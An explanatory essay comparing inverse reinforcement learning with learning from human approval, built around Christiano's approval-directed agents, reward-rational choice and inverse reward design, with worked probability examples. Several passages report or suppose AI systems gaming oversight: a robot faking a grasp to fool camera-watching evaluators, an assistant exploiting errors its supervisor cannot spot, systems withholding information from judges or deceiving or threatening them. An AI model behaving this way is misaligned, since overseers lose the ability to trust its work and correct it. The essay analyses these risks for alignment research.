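# Inverse reinforcement learning as a subtask when learning a supervisor's values

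## Learning from behaviour and learning from feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use a person's behaviour to work out what she wants. A program takes a record of her choices and searches for the goal that best explains them, on the assumption that she was pursuing one. Direct supervision is a cruder alternative in which a person judges what the program produces, and training makes the program more likely to produce what she judged to be good.

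Both methods exist because people find it hard to state their goals in a form that a machine can optimise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which come with no such rule. Direct supervision has become a standard way of fitting language models to people's wishes, which raises the question of what IRL is still needed for when someone is already telling the system how well it is doing.

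The supervisor is the person or group whose wishes the system should serve and who judges its outputs. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what someone wants more. For example, part of a reward function might assign 1 to a customer not needing to write back. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation, such as "Send a short reply to anything that arrives after five o'clock." Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy by trying actions and repeating those that lead to high reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as taking a decision problem with the reward function missing, plus recorded sequences of situations and actions, and finding the reward function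 that best explains the recordings.

Those recordings are demonstrations. Some people demonstrate on request, and may well slow down or exaggerate to help the learner. Others go about their business while a system collects the data, without trying to teach anything. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used demonstrations of the second kind. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

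### From choices back to goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Arora and Doshi report two of his reasons for interest in it. IRL might supply models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify by hand. A reward function also transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the goal behind it stays the same. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three methods for solving the problem and described an obstacle that has persisted since, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The paper characterised the whole set of reward functions under which an observed policy is the best one. This set always includes the function that assigns zero to everything, since under that function no behaviour is worse than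 any other. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposed picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals.

Ng and Russell took the observed behaviour to be optimal. People are not like that, and if the learner insists on optimality, a single slip can rule out the correct goal. So the learner needs an error model, an assumption about how, and how often, a person's choices depart from what would serve her goals. The usual one describes her as Boltzmann-rational: she can pick any option, but better options are exponentially more likely. For a choice between two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

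P(she picks A) = exp(β · r(A)) / ( exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)) )

The parameter β measures her reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the better option almost every time.

Economists had the same formula decades earlier, under the name multinomial logit, but Rawat and Rust point out that they interpret it differently. In the economic interpretation, the person always chooses her best option, and her behaviour looks random only because the observer misses some of what she is responding to. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, and Rawat and Rust credit it with the first use of the formula as a likelihood in IRL. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as the person's error. The algebra can be the same under both interpretations, so the observer cannot tell from the formula whether a surprising choice is a mistake or a response to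 something the observer has not noticed.

Take a small example. A supervisor answers customers' questions, and for each one she can send a short reply, A, or a thorough reply, B. An assistant watches and entertains two hypotheses about her. Under hypothesis 1 she values speed, so A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2 she values thoroughness, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The assistant starts with even odds and assumes β = 2. Then she sends A. The probability of that choice is

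- under hypothesis 1: e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88
- under hypothesis 2: e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12

Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened:

P(hypothesis 1, given one A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Suppose she sends A again. The 0.88 is now the starting point:

P(hypothesis 1, given two A's) = (0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98

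Each A multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by e², or about 7.4, and each B divides them by the same amount. This is a small example of Bayesian IRL, which combines a prior over reward functions with a likelihood for the behaviour to get a posterior that keeps some weight on the less likely hypothesis.

The 0.98 depends partly on the supervisor's choices and partly on the assistant's assumptions. If the assistant had assumed β = 0.5, the first A would have raised the probability only to 0.62, and one or two choices are not enough to determine which β is right. The assistant also assumes that one of its two hypotheses is true. If the supervisor sends short replies because the long template contains an error, neither hypothesis describes her, but the calculation will still give one of them a high probability. Her behaviour does not determine the absolute level of her rewards either.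 Adding 10 to the value of both replies would leave every probability above unchanged because, as Rawat and Rust show, choices of this kind depend only on differences in value.

Real tasks involve more than one choice, so the number in the exponent has to be the long-run value of an action, including everything it leads to. Brown's university lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe the basic procedure as a loop that guesses a reward function, finds the best policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess. This inference takes a lot of computation because each pass requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

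### Judging the system's own outputs

Under direct supervision, the supervisor doesn't have to perform the task, only to rate what the system did, compare it with another attempt, approve it or correct it. Lecture slides from Stanford present the main choice as between asking "How good is this?" and "Which is better?", and recommend the second because it is easier to answer. Comparisons also don't require the supervisor to keep a consistent scale over time, as scores do. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, add a practical reason for using judgments: annotators are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing a good one, and asking users for ideal answers at scale would cost too much.

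OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the clearest early example, a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its movements and said which looked more like a backflip. The system fitted a reward function to those answers, trained the robot to score well on it, and then showed the person new pairs of clips, choosing those where its predictions of the person's answer were least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and judged the resulting backflip less elegant.

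The step from answers to a reward function usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a response y₁ has score r(y₁) and a response y₂ has score r(y₂), then

P(she prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) )

which depends only on the difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). The scores come from a reward model, a learned function (nowadays a neural network) that predicts how the supervisor would score an output. Training adjusts the network so that the answers she actually gave become as probable as possible. Say she has compared the two replies and preferred A. A fresh network that scores both at 0 gives her answer a probability of 0.5. If training opens up a gap of 2 between the scores, the probability rises to 0.88.

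This is the same 0.88 as before, because the Bradley-Terry formula is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. The calculation is the same whether she sent A to a customer or clicked on A in a rating tool. In practice, however, the standard reward model produces a single best-fitting set of scores, while the Bayesian calculation also kept track of the 12 per cent chance that she values thoroughness. Brown lists ignoring alternative hypotheses as one weakness of learning a reward from rankings in this way.

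The trained reward model then scores the system's outputs in place of the supervisor, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. For language models, training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the recorded preferences.

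*Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes this branch of training as optimisation from pairwise preferences, which now come from AI systems as well as humans. In mathematics and programming, developers can also use rule-based rewards that check whether the final answer is right. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the long chains of reasoning and self-correction in systems like DeepSeek-R1 to both rule-based and learned rewards. They add that most tasks have no rule for checking answers, so reward models built from human data still matter.

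Sun and van der Schaar go on to classify RLHF as a kind of IRL because it infers an underlying objective from human feedback. This usage is reasonable and close to one of the positions in the dispute, but makes it hard to ask what inference from behaviour might add to direct supervision. The older usage keeps the two separate, with IRL meaning inference from what people do and direct supervision meaning judgments on the system's own outputs.

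### Copying someone and understanding her

A system can also learn from demonstrations by copying them, without inferring any goal. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, and the policy then takes the action it predicts. Sun and van der Schaar observe that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to reproduce example answers, is behavioural cloning in text. In his slides, Brown contrasts imitation, which answers "How?", with IRL, which answers "Why?".

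In the example of the supervisor with two replies, if hypothesis 1 is true and β is 2, she values speed and sends the short reply, A, 88 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator will match that rate, lapses included, whereas a system that has inferred her goal and acts on it will send A every time. The systems also differ when they are given a third option, a reply shorter than A. The imitator has no record of her choosing it. The other system can rank it, but only if it learned "shorter is better" and not merely "A is better". Meeting that condition is much of the difficulty of IRL.

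Imitators' errors also compound in long tasks. A small error takes the imitator into a situation that the demonstrator never faced, where it has nothing to copy, so it errs again. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard result that, if the imitator errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own situations, the best general guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. If the demonstrator can label the situations that the imitator gets into, the guarantee improves to Tε. With a one per cent error rate and a hundred steps, the first figure is 100, which allows a mistake at every step, and the second is 1.

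Imitation and IRL overlap. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IRL as a tool for imitation. Their method produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function. *Beyond Imitation* analyses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy demonstrations, as a form of IRL and aims to extract a reward from it. So a system's good behaviour is weak evidence that it has identified the goal behind the behaviour it learned from, and also weak evidence that it contains nothing resembling a goal.

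### Which values

"The supervisor's values" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about IRL are sometimes talking about different ones.

What the supervisor wants can mean what she would approve now if the system showed her an output, the goals she is pursuing in the task, or what she would want on reflection, with more time and better information. With the two replies, she may approve the short one because it is ten to six and the reply looks fine. Her goal may be to save customers from having to write again, and the thorough reply serves that goal better if short ones lead to follow-up questions. On reflection, she might decide that customers deserve a full explanation even when they would have been satisfied with less.

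In the 2017 experiments, evaluators approved of behaviour that did not achieve the task's goal. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI reports that this tricked the evaluators. Ratings are the most direct evidence of what a supervisor approves of. Her observed behaviour is evidence of her goals in the task, to the extent that the error model is right. Neither provides much evidence of what she would want on reflection, since by assumption she has not done the reflecting yet.

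Researchers also distinguish ambitious from narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to identify the values by which people judge situations to be good, accurately enough that a system could evaluate situations no human has met and act better than any human would. Narrow value learning aims to produce the behaviour people want in a particular domain, and is expected to do little outside it. Most work on IRL and on learning from preferences is narrow. A narrow system can still exceed human performance if it learns from feedback. An imitator can at best match its supervisor, but a system trained on her feedback can do better, because she can recognise a good backflip without being able to control the robot's joints herself.

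Usage of "narrow" varies a little. Paul Christiano, a co-author of OpenAI's 2017 post, applies it to the learning of instrumental goals and values, the subsidiary things a person wants in the course of getting something done. Under the behavioural definition, a pure imitator counts as a narrow value learner whatever goes on inside it. Under Christiano's, it may not count, or may count only once it is good enough that it must have learned those subsidiary goals. The choice of definition determines whether a system trained only on approval counts as having learned anyone's values.

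Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns mainly from judgments on its own outputs still needs to infer its supervisor's goals from behaviour, and about what it gains if it does. Christiano treats the two as complementary. An approval-directed agent, which takes the action its supervisor would rate most highly, will infer her goals as a subtask whenever that helps it choose actions she would rate well. Others reply that a rating or a comparison is itself human behaviour, so a system that learns from feedback is already inferring goals and should be explicit about how it models human error. Proponents of assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start, want the assistant to infer that function from everything she does, while it is helping her. Still others hold that developers can train a system to behave well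 without its inferring anybody's values.

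## The case that an agent trained on approval will infer values when it helps

Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), argued in the blog post *Learn policies or goals?* that goal inference can be a subtask of approval-seeking. The post probably dates from 2015. Christiano calls his proposal to train agents on approval recent, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) dates that proposal to a series of posts from 2014. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about twenty posts between that proposal and this post. He was therefore writing before the backflip experiment, about a capable learner that nobody had yet built.

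An approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts its supervisor would rate highest if she considered each one at length, so she doesn't have to rate most actions herself. A goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to bring about a particular outcome. In the example of the supervisor who answers customers, a goal-directed assistant looks for the reply that will stop the customer from having to write again, while an approval-directed one looks for the reply she would rate highest. If she rates replies by whether they stop customers from having to write again, and judges this well, both assistants send the same reply.

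Many researchers told Christiano that learning goals looked easier and more powerful than learning policies directly. He lists three versions of this objection:

- A goal plus a model of the world is often the simplest way to represent a policy. "Save customers from writing back", together with some knowledge of customers, covers thousands of cases that a policy would otherwise have to cover one by one, so a learner may need less data and less computation to find the goal.
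- Data about what people want, and about what causes what, already exists in bulk. Ratings of an AI system's individual decisions are expensive, and so are expert demonstrations in a particular field.
- Decisions that maximise approval are never better than the supervisor's judgment, and people would eventually like AI systems to make better decisions than any human.

Christiano grants much of this. His reply is that an approval-directed agent can use goal inference too.

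### Pleasing an alien overseer

Christiano asks the reader to imagine being an agent whose job is to earn the approval of an alien overseer. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, run an IRL algorithm on their behaviour to work out what they value, and then help them get it. If the aliens supply a good IRL algorithm as a hint, the agent can use this strategy even if it could never have invented the algorithm itself. The agent might not start with this strategy, and might later find a better one. But he expects that over the long run it will probably earn at least as much approval as it would have by following the simple strategy throughout.

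The reasoning is about what the agent has to choose from. If IRL is one of its available strategies, then

highest expected approval over all strategies ≥ expected approval from using IRL

This answers the objection about simplicity, since an approval-directed agent is free to represent its policy internally as a goal and a model of the world. The inequality leaves open how long the agent takes to find out which strategy is best. A standard result in online learning gives a rough idea. Suppose the agent has N strategies to choose from, and after each decision it learns how the supervisor would have rated the advice of every one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it keeps shifting its trust towards strategies with good records, then after T decisions its expected average rating falls short of the best strategy's by at most

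√( ln N / 2T )

With 1,000 strategies, the shortfall is at most 0.19 after 100 decisions and at most 0.02 after 10,000. So if IRL is included among many worse strategies, the worse ones can reduce the agent's performance a fair amount early on, but only slightly in the long run. An agent that learns only the rating of the action it took needs many more decisions.

### A few ratings and a lot of watching

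Christiano's answer to the objection about expensive feedback relies on semi-supervised learning, in which a learner combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Here the labels are ratings, and the unlabelled examples are observations of cause and effect and of the overseer's behaviour. He thinks the agent needs only enough approval data to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer acts to bring about the outcomes she desires, and that she approves when the agent's actions do the same. The agent never directly observes which outcomes she desires, but it can infer them mostly from her behaviour and then use them to predict her ratings.

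Some made-up numbers show how this could work. The supervisor has sent two short replies, and the assistant is 98 per cent sure that she values speed. It doesn't yet know whether her ratings have anything to do with her goals, and gives even odds to two possibilities. If they do, she approves of an output that serves her goal 90 per cent of the time and of one that doesn't 10 per cent of the time. If they don't, she approves of anything half the time. The assistant sends five short replies and she approves of all five. The probability of that is

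- if her ratings follow her goals: about 0.98 × 0.9⁵ = 0.58
- if they don't: 0.5⁵ = 0.03

which takes the assistant from even odds to 95 per cent confidence that her ratings follow her goals. Now it has to handle a refund for the first time. She has never rated a refund, but the assistant has watched her give them, and is 98 per cent sure that she likes to be generous. It can predict that she would approve of a generous refund with probability 0.86. Without the link between ratings and goals, the prediction would be 0.5.

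The assistant draws its conclusion about refunds entirely from the supervisor's behaviour, and the five ratings only justify using behaviour in this way. The assistant also assumes that a link it confirmed on replies holds for refunds. If the supervisor gives refunds generously herself but would want an assistant to ask first, the assistant will get this wrong, and no amount of watching her give refunds will correct it.

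Christiano thinks that even the few ratings may be unnecessary. Approving is one of an overseer's actions, so the hypothesis about her approval is a special case of the hypothesis about her actions in general, and a person could infer both without seeing any approval data. Other researchers have made the idea that feedback is a kind of behaviour central to their own position.

Developers now train language models in a similar order, first on a huge amount of text that people wrote for their own purposes and then on a much smaller number of judgments. That fits Christiano's expectation that most of the information would come from data without ratings. It's weaker evidence for his account of how an agent would use that information, because a model could draw on the text to predict ratings without representing anyone's goals as such.

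### Why not start with IRL

An approval-directed agent may end up using IRL, but it treats IRL as a means to an end. This is Christiano's main reason for not taking the simpler route of building an IRL agent directly. The approval-directed agent can recognise that the utility function it has inferred (a reward function, in the terms used so far) is only an approximation, and depart from it when it predicts that people would object to the consequences. Suppose the assistant has inferred that shorter is better, and a customer reports that a product has caught fire. An agent that simply maximises the inferred function sends a one-line reply, while an approval-directed agent can predict that the supervisor would be appalled by this and write a fuller one.

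Taylor et al. (2016) describe how a value-learning system could cause harm by becoming confident of the wrong answer. If it concluded that people ultimately value the internal sensation of pleasure, it might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates. An approval-directed agent would do this only if it predicted that people would approve. In *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed, so a learner would have to model them very badly before it did something that harmful.

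This protection depends on where the agent's predictions of approval come from, and I expect his own answer about feedback that is hard to obtain to cause problems here.

If most of the agent's predictions of approval come from the desires it has inferred, then getting those desires wrong will make it predict the wrong ratings too. It will not foresee the objections that would have led it to depart from what it inferred. The inferred desires can be corrected only where the agent has separate evidence about approval, such as actual ratings or what people say about similar cases. The fewer ratings the agent uses, the more its safety depends on the other evidence.

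Christiano's other reason is that approval makes explicit the standard that designers of IRL algorithms need for comparing designs. An algorithm is good if it lets the AI system find actions that earn high approval. A capable system can then take over part of the design work. This matters to Christiano because he thinks scaling IRL to very intelligent agents needs a lot more work, and he isn't sure that a "right" algorithm exists. In particular, he doubts that existing accounts show how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad.

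### What the guarantee covers

In Christiano's argument, "at least as well" means with at least as much approval. Suppose IRL leads the assistant to a plain reply that solves the customer's problem, and the supervisor would rate it 0.8. Another reply reads better but omits a step the customer needs, and the supervisor would rate it 0.9 because she wouldn't notice the omission. The approval-directed assistant sends the second reply, which does better than IRL by Christiano's measure but leaves the customer worse off. The argument therefore supports the claim that approval-seeking is at least as good for the supervisor as IRL only to the extent that her ratings track what she wants.

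The words "over the long run" also matter, because a weak learner may never discover that inferring goals is a good strategy, or may need so many ratings to learn when to trust it that a purpose-built IRL system would have served better in the meantime. The hint in the alien story helps the agent discover the strategy but doesn't help much with knowing when to trust it, which the agent still has to learn from ratings.

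A guarantee about average ratings offers very little protection in rare, high-stakes decisions, because one disaster in 10,000 decisions lowers the average by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An example from Christiano shows how much depends on the way the supervisor uses the scale. An agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and that its supervisor knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off, so it crosses. If she instead rates the consequences, giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, the agent still expects 0.99 for crossing but 0.999 for the detour, so it takes the detour. The drawback is that ordinary differences, like the one between a good route and a slightly slower one, then have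 to fit into a thousandth of the scale, where careless rating would swamp them.

Christiano wants the agent to ask for feedback in unfamiliar situations. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports his example of a phone that interrupts a call to alert its owner to a calendar event. The phone has never done anything like this and can't tell whether it was right to interrupt. It sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who studies it, asks the owner how he felt and tells the phone whether it did well. Because the phone selects the most informative decisions, the evaluator doesn't have to review them all. But the feedback arrives after the agent has acted, which is acceptable for a phone alert but too late if the agent is building a bridge. The phone also has to recognize that the situation is new, an ability that Taylor et al. call inductive ambiguity identification and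 list among their open problems.

### Her values or her ratings

Even a capable learner with plenty of feedback might learn something other than the supervisor's values. In the refund example, the assistant considered only whether her ratings follow her goals or are unrelated to them. She might instead approve of whatever seems to her to serve her goals. For replies she can easily check, this hypothesis predicts the same ratings as the hypothesis that she approves of what really serves her goals, so five approvals of such replies don't change the relative odds of the two.

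Then the assistant sends a reply that looks complete but contains an error she can't spot. The chance that she approves is 0.1 if she approves only of what really serves her goals, and 0.9 if she approves of what looks good to her. She approves, so the odds shift nine to one towards the second hypothesis. The assistant's reasoning is sound, because the second hypothesis better describes how she rates, and more feedback of the same kind will make the assistant more confident in it. The assistant may also have inferred her goals quite accurately, since it needs them to predict what will look good to her. An agent can therefore infer its supervisor's values because doing so helps, as Christiano expects, and then use them to predict her reactions while doing little to promote them.

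*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on a learned model of user feedback, requires both that the agent understand its user's intentions and that its behaviour achieve them robustly. Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect the agent to understand those intentions, but whether its behaviour will achieve them is a separate question.

Christiano later worked on a closely related problem with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief could take the diamond and leave the camera picture unchanged, and the system might know this when the people don't. The researchers want to train a part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people know the answer.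 That part could do well on those cases either by reporting what the system knows or by predicting what a person looking at the camera picture would say. Both methods give the right answer in every case that people can label correctly, but they give different answers in the cases where people most need help.

Training could favour either a system that picks whatever it expects to score highly or one that just tries to do the task. When the two would act differently, the first will score higher if it understands its situation well, and training rewards the higher score. But training strengthens what a system already does. If a system never considers how people will rate it, training has no such reasoning to strengthen, and the system may settle on doing the task. Neither argument seems decisive for systems in general, and the answer may depend on how often the supervisor's mistakes turn up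 in training.

Christiano's early proposal to apply approval inside the agent as well would help here. The agent would take each step of its reasoning because the supervisor would rate that step highly, and she would presumably give a low rating to a search for gaps in her own checking. Such an agent wouldn't try to exploit her errors even if it could predict them. But to train it this way, she would need some way to see its reasoning, and rating finished replies doesn't provide one.

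### A human and an AI judging the next AI

This leaves the objection that approval can't exceed the supervisor's judgment. IRL could exceed human ability by modeling a person's decisions as a rational part plus errors, discarding the errors, and pursuing the rational part with better algorithms and a better model of the world. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it remains to be seen whether it can work. He prefers what he calls bootstrapping, in which the supervisor judges the agent's actions with the help of another approval-directed agent. Christiano sees grounds for optimism as long as the two together are smart enough to evaluate the new agent's actions.

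Kumar describes a sequence in which people train System 1 with their own judgment, then use System 1 to help evaluate the more capable System 2, and System 2 to help evaluate System 3. At each stage the judges are less capable than the system they judge, but they can make up for some of this by taking more time. Christiano compares this to an amateur chess player trying to understand a stronger player's move. A few minutes won't be enough, but in a few hours she could go through the alternatives and understand it properly. Similarly, a judge could spend hours on a decision that the machine made in a second.

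More time doesn't help if the judges lack information that the agent has. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says the judges need to know everything the AI system knows "and nothing more". In his example, an AI system chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the system has evidence that the diamond is in box A, the judges need that evidence, or they may reward it for choosing B. If it has no evidence, they don't need any either, since it couldn't have acted on the answer. This requirement is much easier to meet than evaluating the whole future that an action leads to, but it is still hard, because the judges have to get the information from a system that may be able to earn a higher rating by withholding some of it. Taylor et al. include this problem, which they call informed oversight, in the same list of open problems, and credit Christiano as a strong influence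 on it.

In a fuller version of the proposal, Christiano has the operator consult additional agents to find faults in the first agent's suggestions. For this to work, he says, the agents must be able to learn to give explanations that a person can assess, and they must be unable to get high scores by any other means, such as deceiving or threatening that person. If either condition fails, the judges' approval of a new system is weak evidence that its actions are good.

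The helpers also have to be trustworthy, and each one's training depended on the helpers before it. Suppose that every stage has a 1 per cent chance of producing a system that no longer judges as the supervisor would want, and that later stages never correct this. After 50 stages, the chance that the system still judges as she would want is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Careful checking might make failure at each stage much less likely, and people might catch and repair some failures, but the supervisor becomes less able to notice them as the systems' abilities further exceed her own. Christiano told Kumar that he worries about this. He compares a complex intelligent machine to a large organisation whose work no single member can understand, and which may end up pursuing goals that its members wouldn't like.

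Some kinds of ability may not fit the scheme. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Christiano has acknowledged that ALBA, his later design for building up aligned systems in stages, works only for systems that get their abilities through learning, and not for those that rely on forms of thinking that are hard to learn, such as search and logic. A system that finds a plan by searching through millions of possibilities may have no explanation for its choice except that the plan scored highest. Its judges would then need another way to check the plan before approving it.

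## The case that feedback is itself behaviour to be interpreted

Christiano suggested that approving is also something an overseer does, so a good model of her behaviour would cover her ratings too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general theory of reward learning on that idea. Whether the supervisor clicks on a reply or sends it, the system needs some account of what else she could have done and why she chose that action.

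If that is right, people's feedback has to be interpreted just as their demonstrations do. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that RLHF assumes people's labels correspond directly to their underlying reward function, apart from some Boltzmann noise. This assumption is a theory of how people answer questions, and like a theory of how people drive, it can be wrong.

### Options and groundings

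Jeon and colleagues call a piece of behaviour a reward-rational choice if they can model it as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two replies on a screen, or implicit. A reward function scores only trajectories, meaning whole sequences of situations and actions, so it can't directly score the sentence "Do not go over the water" or a hand on a switch. They therefore also need a grounding function, which maps each option to one or more trajectories the robot might follow. It maps the sentence to all the routes that stay off the water, and the sentence's score is the average reward of those routes.

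Write C for the set of options and ψ for the grounding function. The Boltzmann formula becomes

P(she picks c, given r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Bayes' rule then updates the system's beliefs about the reward function:

P(r, given c) ∝ P(she picks c, given r) × P(r)

This extends the earlier calculation about the two replies to any number of options and many kinds of act. Only the options and the grounding differ between kinds.

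| What the person does | What she could have done | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | Picked either one | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Shown any possible trajectory | The trajectories themselves |
| Switches the robot off | Pressed the switch or left it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Given +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
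| Gives an instruction | Given any other relevant instruction | The trajectories that fit the words |
| Leaves a room in some state | Left it in any other state | The past behaviour that would have led to that state |

Rewards and punishments are the type of feedback closest to ordinary ratings. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. So −1 means "worse than I expected", which is compatible with quite good work. The supervisor might give a new assistant a thumbs-up for a clumsy reply, then a thumbs-down for the same reply six months later because she has come to expect better. A naive learner, which treats +1 and −1 as amounts of reward, would have to conclude that her taste had changed.

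The state of a room is at the other extreme, since nobody is trying to communicate anything. If people could reach a place by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, they have probably been avoiding the carpet. A robot can infer that it should keep off it too, without having watched anyone walk.

### A comparison, a demonstration and an off-switch

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the inference with a robot that has to get around a rug to reach a goal. The reward function has three weights, for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. They let β grow without limit, which means the person never errs. Each choice then rules out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher.

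In the comparison, the person sees two routes to the goal, one of which crosses the rug, and picks the other. Her choice rules out the half of the reward functions under which going on the rug is good. The robot learns nothing about the goal from it, because both routes end there.

In the demonstration, she shows the robot a route around the rug, and the robot treats her as having rejected every other route she could have shown. Some of those cross the rug, so going on the rug can't be good. Some never reach the goal, so reaching it can't be bad. Others graze the edge of the rug, so getting it dirty can't be good either. If we count only whether each weight is positive or negative, there are eight combinations to start with. The comparison leaves four of them, while the demonstration leaves one because it amounts to comparing her route with all the alternatives at once.

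Now suppose the robot has arrived at the edge of the rug, with three squares of rug between it and the goal, and the person switches it off. Pressing the switch stands for staying at the edge, and leaving it alone stands for crossing. If staying there scores 0, and we ignore dirt, her choice implies that

3 × (weight of a rug square) + (weight of the goal) ≤ 0

The press rules out every reward function under which reaching the goal makes up for crossing the rug. If the goal is worth 1, each square of rug must carry a penalty of at least a third. The press is also consistent with a harmless rug and a bad goal, since she would have stopped the robot for that reason too, but the demonstration rules out that explanation.

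With a realistic β, no single choice rules out any hypothesis about her values, but a choice is more informative when it is made from a larger set of options. Take β = 2, and suppose that if she cares about some feature, the option she chose is worth 1 to her and the others 0, and that if she doesn't, all the options are worth the same. With one alternative, she picks that option with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.5 if she doesn't, so her choice multiplies the odds that she cares by about 1.8. With nine alternatives, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.1, so her choice multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

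A demonstration provides this extra information because the person searches the options herself. Nobody could show her every route across a large grid and ask which was best. But the robot has to guess which routes she was choosing from, whereas a comparison shows her both options explicitly. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about this implicit set of options can make the inference worse.

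Once every signal has the same mathematical form, a system can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, and can also calculate which type of feedback would be most informative to request. In simulated gridworlds, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. *MAVRL* (2026) still combines feedback this way, inferring one reward function from several types, each with its own likelihood. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses reward-rational choice to model demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which tests six types using synthetic feedback, notes that only a few studies have compared feedback types.

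The person's choice of signal is also evidence. If she switched the robot off when she could have corrected its path, she presumably thought that no correction would be enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated a case in which every available correction led through lava, and a robot that reasoned this way became more confident that lava was bad. The same reasoning did harm when the simulated person chose between signals at random, because the robot drew conclusions from choices that carried no information.

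### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even when a designer writes down a reward function, the system should treat it as evidence about what she wants, written with particular situations in mind.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well on those terrains. Then the robot comes across lava, to which her function gives an arbitrary value because she never thought about it. A robot that maximises the function literally may drive into the lava.

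Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, as judged by the reward function they really want:

P(she writes r̃, given r) ∝ exp(β · expected r of the behaviour that r̃ produces in that environment)

Here r is the reward function Alice wants and r̃ is the one she writes. Her function leads the robot along dirt and around grass, which is good evidence that she prefers dirt. But her environment contained no lava, so a function that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it. What she wrote therefore gives the robot no reason to change its beliefs about lava.

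The robot can be uncertain about lava and still cross it. Suppose crossing is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. A robot that maximises expected reward uses the average, 0, and takes the shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and plan for the worst of them, so it counts the lava as −1 and goes round.

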